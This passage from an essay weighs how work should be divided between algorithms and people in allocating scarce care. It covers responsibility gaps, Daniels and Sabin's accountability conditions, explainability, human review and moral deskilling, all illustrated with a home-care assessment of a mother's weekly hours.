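Daniel Tigard argues that no responsibility gap exists in such a case, because it was a mistake to demand somebody to blame. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, suggest that this dispute repeats an older one about how much attitudes such as resentment should matter in a theory of responsibility. Patients can get explanations and compensation before philosophers settle the dispute. The greater danger may be that an organisation holds the wrong person responsible. Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", in which the human user takes the blame for a system they did not design and could hardly influence. A clinician who signs an insurer's automated refusals could easily be in that position.

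### Whether some gaps are welcome

Danaher thinks that people should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. He calls a choice tragic when meeting one moral obligation means failing another. A doctor who can save only one of two patients may choose as well as anyone could and still feel that she wronged the patient who died. People cope by pretending there was no conflict, passing the choice to someone else, or making it and living with the guilt. Passing the choice to another person only moves the burden, whereas a machine feels no distress. But delegating to a machine spares people that distress only if nobody insists on holding them responsible for its choice.

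Danaher would delegate only tragic choices, and only to reliable systems that take the competing obligations into account. He replies to Di Nucci that a decision to delegate can be blameless even when the choice itself could not be. He also considers the objection that organisations will use their machines to avoid responsibility, as critics say Facebook did when it blamed a complex algorithm for helping advertisers to target antisemites. He answers that an organisation should first show openly that the choice really is tragic, and that an insurance fund could compensate people for unexpected harm.

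This is a good argument against punishing an assessor who made a hard choice honestly, but a much weaker one for excusing an agency from explaining the choice. Danaher accepts that a deliberately opaque system may sometimes be better because it hides the trade-off, but a system that hides the trade-off from managers also hides it from the family that was turned down. The shortage that forces a tragic choice is often the result of someone's decision too. Seattle's committee stopped choosing between patients when there was enough money to treat them all, and the members' discomfort was one reminder that more money would help. Having a machine choose would have spared them that discomfort without preventing the patients' deaths.

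### Four conditions for a fair limit

People who disagree about what limit on care is fair may still agree on a fair way to set one. Norman Daniels and James Sabin developed this idea in the late 1990s as "accountability for reasonableness". Their approach, which the Western Cape later used for dialysis, has four conditions.

| Condition | How an algorithm can help | What people have to do |
|---|---|---|
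| Public reasons: anyone can find out the limit and the reasons for it | Apply a published rule and show each applicant her own calculation | Publish the rule and defend its weights |
| Relevant reasons: fair-minded people would accept that the reasons bear on meeting needs with limited money | Test whether a factor such as postcode changes the results | Decide which factors ought to count |
| Appeal: people can challenge a decision, and new arguments can change the rule | Find similar cases and recalculate them under a new rule | Listen to the argument, with authority to act on it |
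| Enforcement: someone makes sure that the other three conditions hold | Report missed deadlines and unusual patterns | Investigate, order changes and impose penalties |

An algorithm can help in every row, but it cannot meet any of the conditions alone. The second condition is the hardest to delegate. Software could calculate that counting family help saves a fifth of the budget, but people who can defend their answer to the mother should decide whether her daughter's presence is a fair reason to give her less care.

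### Whether a fair procedure must be explainable

The first condition seems to rule out models that nobody can explain. The philosopher Alex John London thinks accuracy matters more than explanation. Doctors have long prescribed drugs such as aspirin and lithium without fully understanding how they work, because there was good evidence that the drugs were effective. If doctors used only explainable models, they might have to accept less accurate ones.

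Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022), in *“Just” accuracy?*, reply that accuracy is not enough when a model helps to decide who goes without treatment. Their example is liver transplants. The usual score uses three blood measurements to estimate a patient's risk of dying on the waiting list. A newer British system uses seven facts about the donor and 21 about the patient to give each liver to the patient in whom it should last longest. Doctors can still see how much each fact contributes. Neural networks, which find complicated patterns in data, may predict survival better, but nobody can see how much each fact counted. Even if a network never receives a patient's occupation or address, it might in effect reconstruct them from clinical details, and a patient who did not get the liver could not find out whether this had affected the decision.

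People taking lithium want to know whether it will help, and good trials can show that. London's comparison leaves out a different question, which is why a patient was passed over for a liver that went to someone else. An accurate forecast is an answer only if she also accepts that livers should go where they will last longest.

Yet a hospital could publish and defend that rule, let her check the facts it recorded about her, and test the network for errors that fall mainly on one group, without explaining how the network works. Rueda and colleagues accept something similar for the near future. They want hospitals that use opaque models to explain at least why they adopted the models, how they trained them and which ethical criteria govern the allocation. They also worry less about opacity when everyone will eventually receive the treatment and the model only sets the order.

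For a procedure to be fair, explaining the value weights and the final decision matters more than explaining the forecast. An opaque forecast still disadvantages someone with a rare condition, because nobody can tell her whether the model took her condition into account.

### Four ways to divide the work

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Aziz Huq (2020), a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues for a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision instead of a human one. He considers arguments from accuracy, from people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, from the quality of a machine's reasoning and from wider social effects, and finds that none of them justifies a general right to a human decision. A well-calibrated tool would have to perform well and respect due process, privacy and equality. His argument covers only decisions by government, and he says that machines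 should not make morally charged judgements. So even on his view, an algorithm should not decide how much the daughter's exhaustion counts.

The law professor Cary Coglianese defends Huq in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024). He points out that human officials can give people only cursory attention or keep them waiting for years. Huq also doubts that people always find a human decision more dignified. An applicant may find it easier to tell a screen than a stranger that she can no longer wash herself. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object to arguments for algorithms that start from how bad human decisions are. They say such arguments oversimplify both human and algorithmic decisions, and that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations.

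Human review can also add mistakes. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, Huq imagines wealthy parents who appeal against low grades their children deserved and persuade fallible officials to raise them. The effect of review depends on which cases reviewers see. Suppose a tool makes 10,000 decisions and gets 500 wrong. Reviewers correct 60% of the wrong decisions they see but also wrongly change 4% of the right ones.

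| Cases that reviewers see | Mistakes corrected | Mistakes added | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| All 10,000 | 300 | 380 | 580 |
| 1,000 appeals, 300 of them justified | 180 | 28 | 348 |
| 1,000 appeals, 30 of them justified | 18 | 39 | 521 |

With these invented figures, checking everything makes matters worse, and so do appeals that come mainly from people like Huq's parents. Appeals from people with good grounds help a great deal. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argues for an individual right to challenge AI decisions in addition to rules for whole systems. The third row shows why it helps to have both, since nobody appealed 200 of the mistakes in that row and only an audit of the whole system could find them.

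Washington State's law lets software approve requests but allows only people to deny them. This suits an insurer that can pay for an unnecessary scan without taking one from somebody else. It suits a home care programme with a waiting list less well, because a wrong approval can use up hours that another family needs. The law would also have to treat a partial award as a denial. If the mother requested 20 hours and the agency's software calculated 12, counting that as an approval would mean that no person reviewed her request.

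A third proposal leaves forecasts and arithmetic to the algorithm, while people set the value weights and decide on exceptions. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) suggests considering individualization, uncertainty and harm before applying such a rule to someone. For the mother, an assessor could ask whether the formula accounts for what is unusual about her household, how uncertain its forecast is for someone like her, and what would happen to her if it were wrong, which would matter a lot with a lit stove in the house.

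The fourth proposal is a full human decision, in which an algorithm may advise but a professional decides every case. Omeljančiuk and colleagues want something close to this in medicine. Their requirements include that clinical judgement comes first and that clinicians are never forced to follow a system. They add that a clinician who ignores a tool shown to reduce errors, without good reason, is failing in her professional duty. The main drawback of the proposal is inconsistency. The US Supreme Court stopped treating federal sentencing guidelines as binding in 2005, and Huq notes that differences between judges' sentences then rose sharply, almost doubling in some places.

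| Proposal | Delay | Money | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-calibrated machine decision | Short for most, long for anyone who needs the agency to correct the tool | Testing, audits and better data | Lowest for people with the same recorded answers |
| Automatic approval, human denial | Short for approvals, longer for everyone else | Reviewers, and care that wrong approvals pay for | Some, among the cases that reviewers read |
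| Human weights and exceptions | Hearings before the rule starts, then extra time for unusual cases | Hearings, trained assessors and checks on their changes | Some, among exceptions |
| Full human decision | Longest for most people | Professional time on every case | Highest |

The cost of human time is easy to exaggerate. If Australia's home care assessors spent an extra hour on each of their roughly 200,000 assessments a year, the extra work would take about 118 more people, each working 1,700 hours a year. A national programme could probably afford that, but it might struggle to find qualified staff.

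### What people object to

Surveys show that many people dislike machines making moral decisions. *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), by Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray, reported nine studies covering driving, law, medicine and war. Participants objected partly because they thought machines could not fully think or feel. They still objected when the machine's decision turned out well. Limiting the machine to giving advice was one of the more promising ways to reduce their objections.

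Berkeley Dietvorst and Daniel Bartels found a different reason why people object to algorithms in *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs* (2022). Their participants expected algorithms to maximise some measured outcome, and thought this was the wrong way to make a moral trade-off. They also objected to human employees who were trained to decide in the same way. Oregon's commissioners reacted in much the same way to their first list, although its formula was simple enough to work out by hand.

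Later studies suggest that people care about accuracy too. Rueda and colleagues cite Nussberger and colleagues (2022), who found that people value AI they can understand but tend to choose accuracy when they can't have both, including when the AI allocates scarce medical treatment. Rueda and colleagues also describe two citizens' juries, in which members of the public hear evidence before giving a view. Most jurors preferred the more accurate system for kidney transplants but put explanations first in criminal justice.

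An objection to machine decisions does not by itself show that patients lose anything. Huq thinks the demand for a human decision-maker may be little more than an aesthetic preference, and that today's children may grow up to find machine decisions ordinary. Acting on such a preference can also do harm. In 2018, under pressure from residents, Flint, Michigan, stopped using a model that was very good at finding defective water pipes. The people who made the choices instead found far fewer.

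People usually have reasons for objecting to algorithms making these decisions, and others can examine those reasons. Dietvorst and Bartels found that people expect an algorithm to maximise a total and ignore how badly one person loses. That is a good objection if the algorithm really does this, but the remedy is to change the rule, since a person who applied the same rule would do the same harm. Bigman and Gray found that people object partly because they think machines cannot feel. This objection is harder to assess, because philosophers disagree about whether a moral judge must be able to feel. Distrust can also cause harm if families stop applying for help because they expect a machine to refuse them.

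### Losing the habit of deciding

Shannon Vallor argues in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2014) that machines might also weaken people's ability to make moral decisions. Like Aristotle, she thinks people acquire practical wisdom by repeatedly noticing what matters in a situation and responding to it. When machine tools reduced the need for skilled craftsmen, fewer people learned the craft. If machines take over moral work, people may similarly lose the skill they need to notice when a machine is wrong.

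There is little direct evidence on whether relying on algorithms weakens moral skill, partly because researchers have no agreed test of it. The closest evidence concerns a visual skill. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients. After it was introduced, they found one in 22.4% of patients when working without it. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so something else may have caused the fall. Doctors can also learn from a missed growth that turns up later, whereas an assessor who gave a family too few hours of care may never find out.

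Vallor's title mentions upskilling because she thinks technology could also help people develop moral skills. An assessor who no longer has to add up scores could spend the time talking to the daughter. But keeping a person in the decision does not guarantee that they practise moral judgement, since a reviewer who clears a file every two minutes hardly exercises it. An agency could protect the skill with little extra work by having assessors write down how many hours they would give and why before they see the algorithm's figure. Their answers would also show where they and the algorithm disagree.

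### The mother's 20 hours under two proposals

The agency subtracted eight hours for her daughter's help and offered the mother 12. The table shows what people and the algorithm would each do under two of the proposals. Huq allows some review of individual cases, so the middle column is a stricter version of his idea.

| Part | Well-calibrated machine decision | Human weights and exceptions |
|---|---|---|
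| Gathering facts | An assessor fills in the questionnaire | An assessor fills in the questionnaire and notes anything it leaves out |
| Predicting outcomes | An algorithm that the agency has tested | The same algorithm |
| Setting value weights | Agency officials, before the tool goes into use | A public body, which hears from patients and carers and publishes its reasons |
| Applying the rule | The algorithm: 20 − 8 = 12 hours | The algorithm: 20 − 8 = 12 hours |
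| Considering an exception | Nobody changes her hours, but auditors look for groups that the tool treats badly | The assessor may change her hours if she gives written reasons |
| Answering for the result | The agency answers for the tool's performance and for errors in her record | The agency does the same, and a named official explains the mother's award to the daughter |

Suppose eight hours is a fair deduction for most families, but three would be fair where a relative is as worn out as this daughter. The mother should then get 17 hours. If people can make exceptions, an assessor who sees the daughter's condition can award those 17 hours that week. Under the machine proposal, the mother gets 12 hours until an audit shows that families like hers are breaking down and the agency changes the deduction.

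The machine proposal may do better for other families. If 100 households in the same position were each five hours a week short, each would lose 260 hours a year. Under the machine proposal, an audit and correction that took a year would limit their combined loss to 26,000 hours. Under the system with exceptions, if assessors noticed the problem in 60 of the households, the other 40 would lose 10,400 hours a year for as long as the rule stayed the same. Their combined loss would pass 26,000 hours after two and a half years. Some assessors would also give extra hours to families who should have received 12.

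The agency can avoid most of this by using the exceptions to correct the rule. Sixty written reasons that all mention an exhausted relative are good evidence that the deduction is wrong. If the agency changes it after a year, 40 households lose 10,400 hours in total instead of 100 households losing 26,000. The agency could use an audit to find out how soon such relatives stop coping, but somebody at the agency would still have to decide how much unpaid care it is fair to expect from them, and defend that decision to the daughter.
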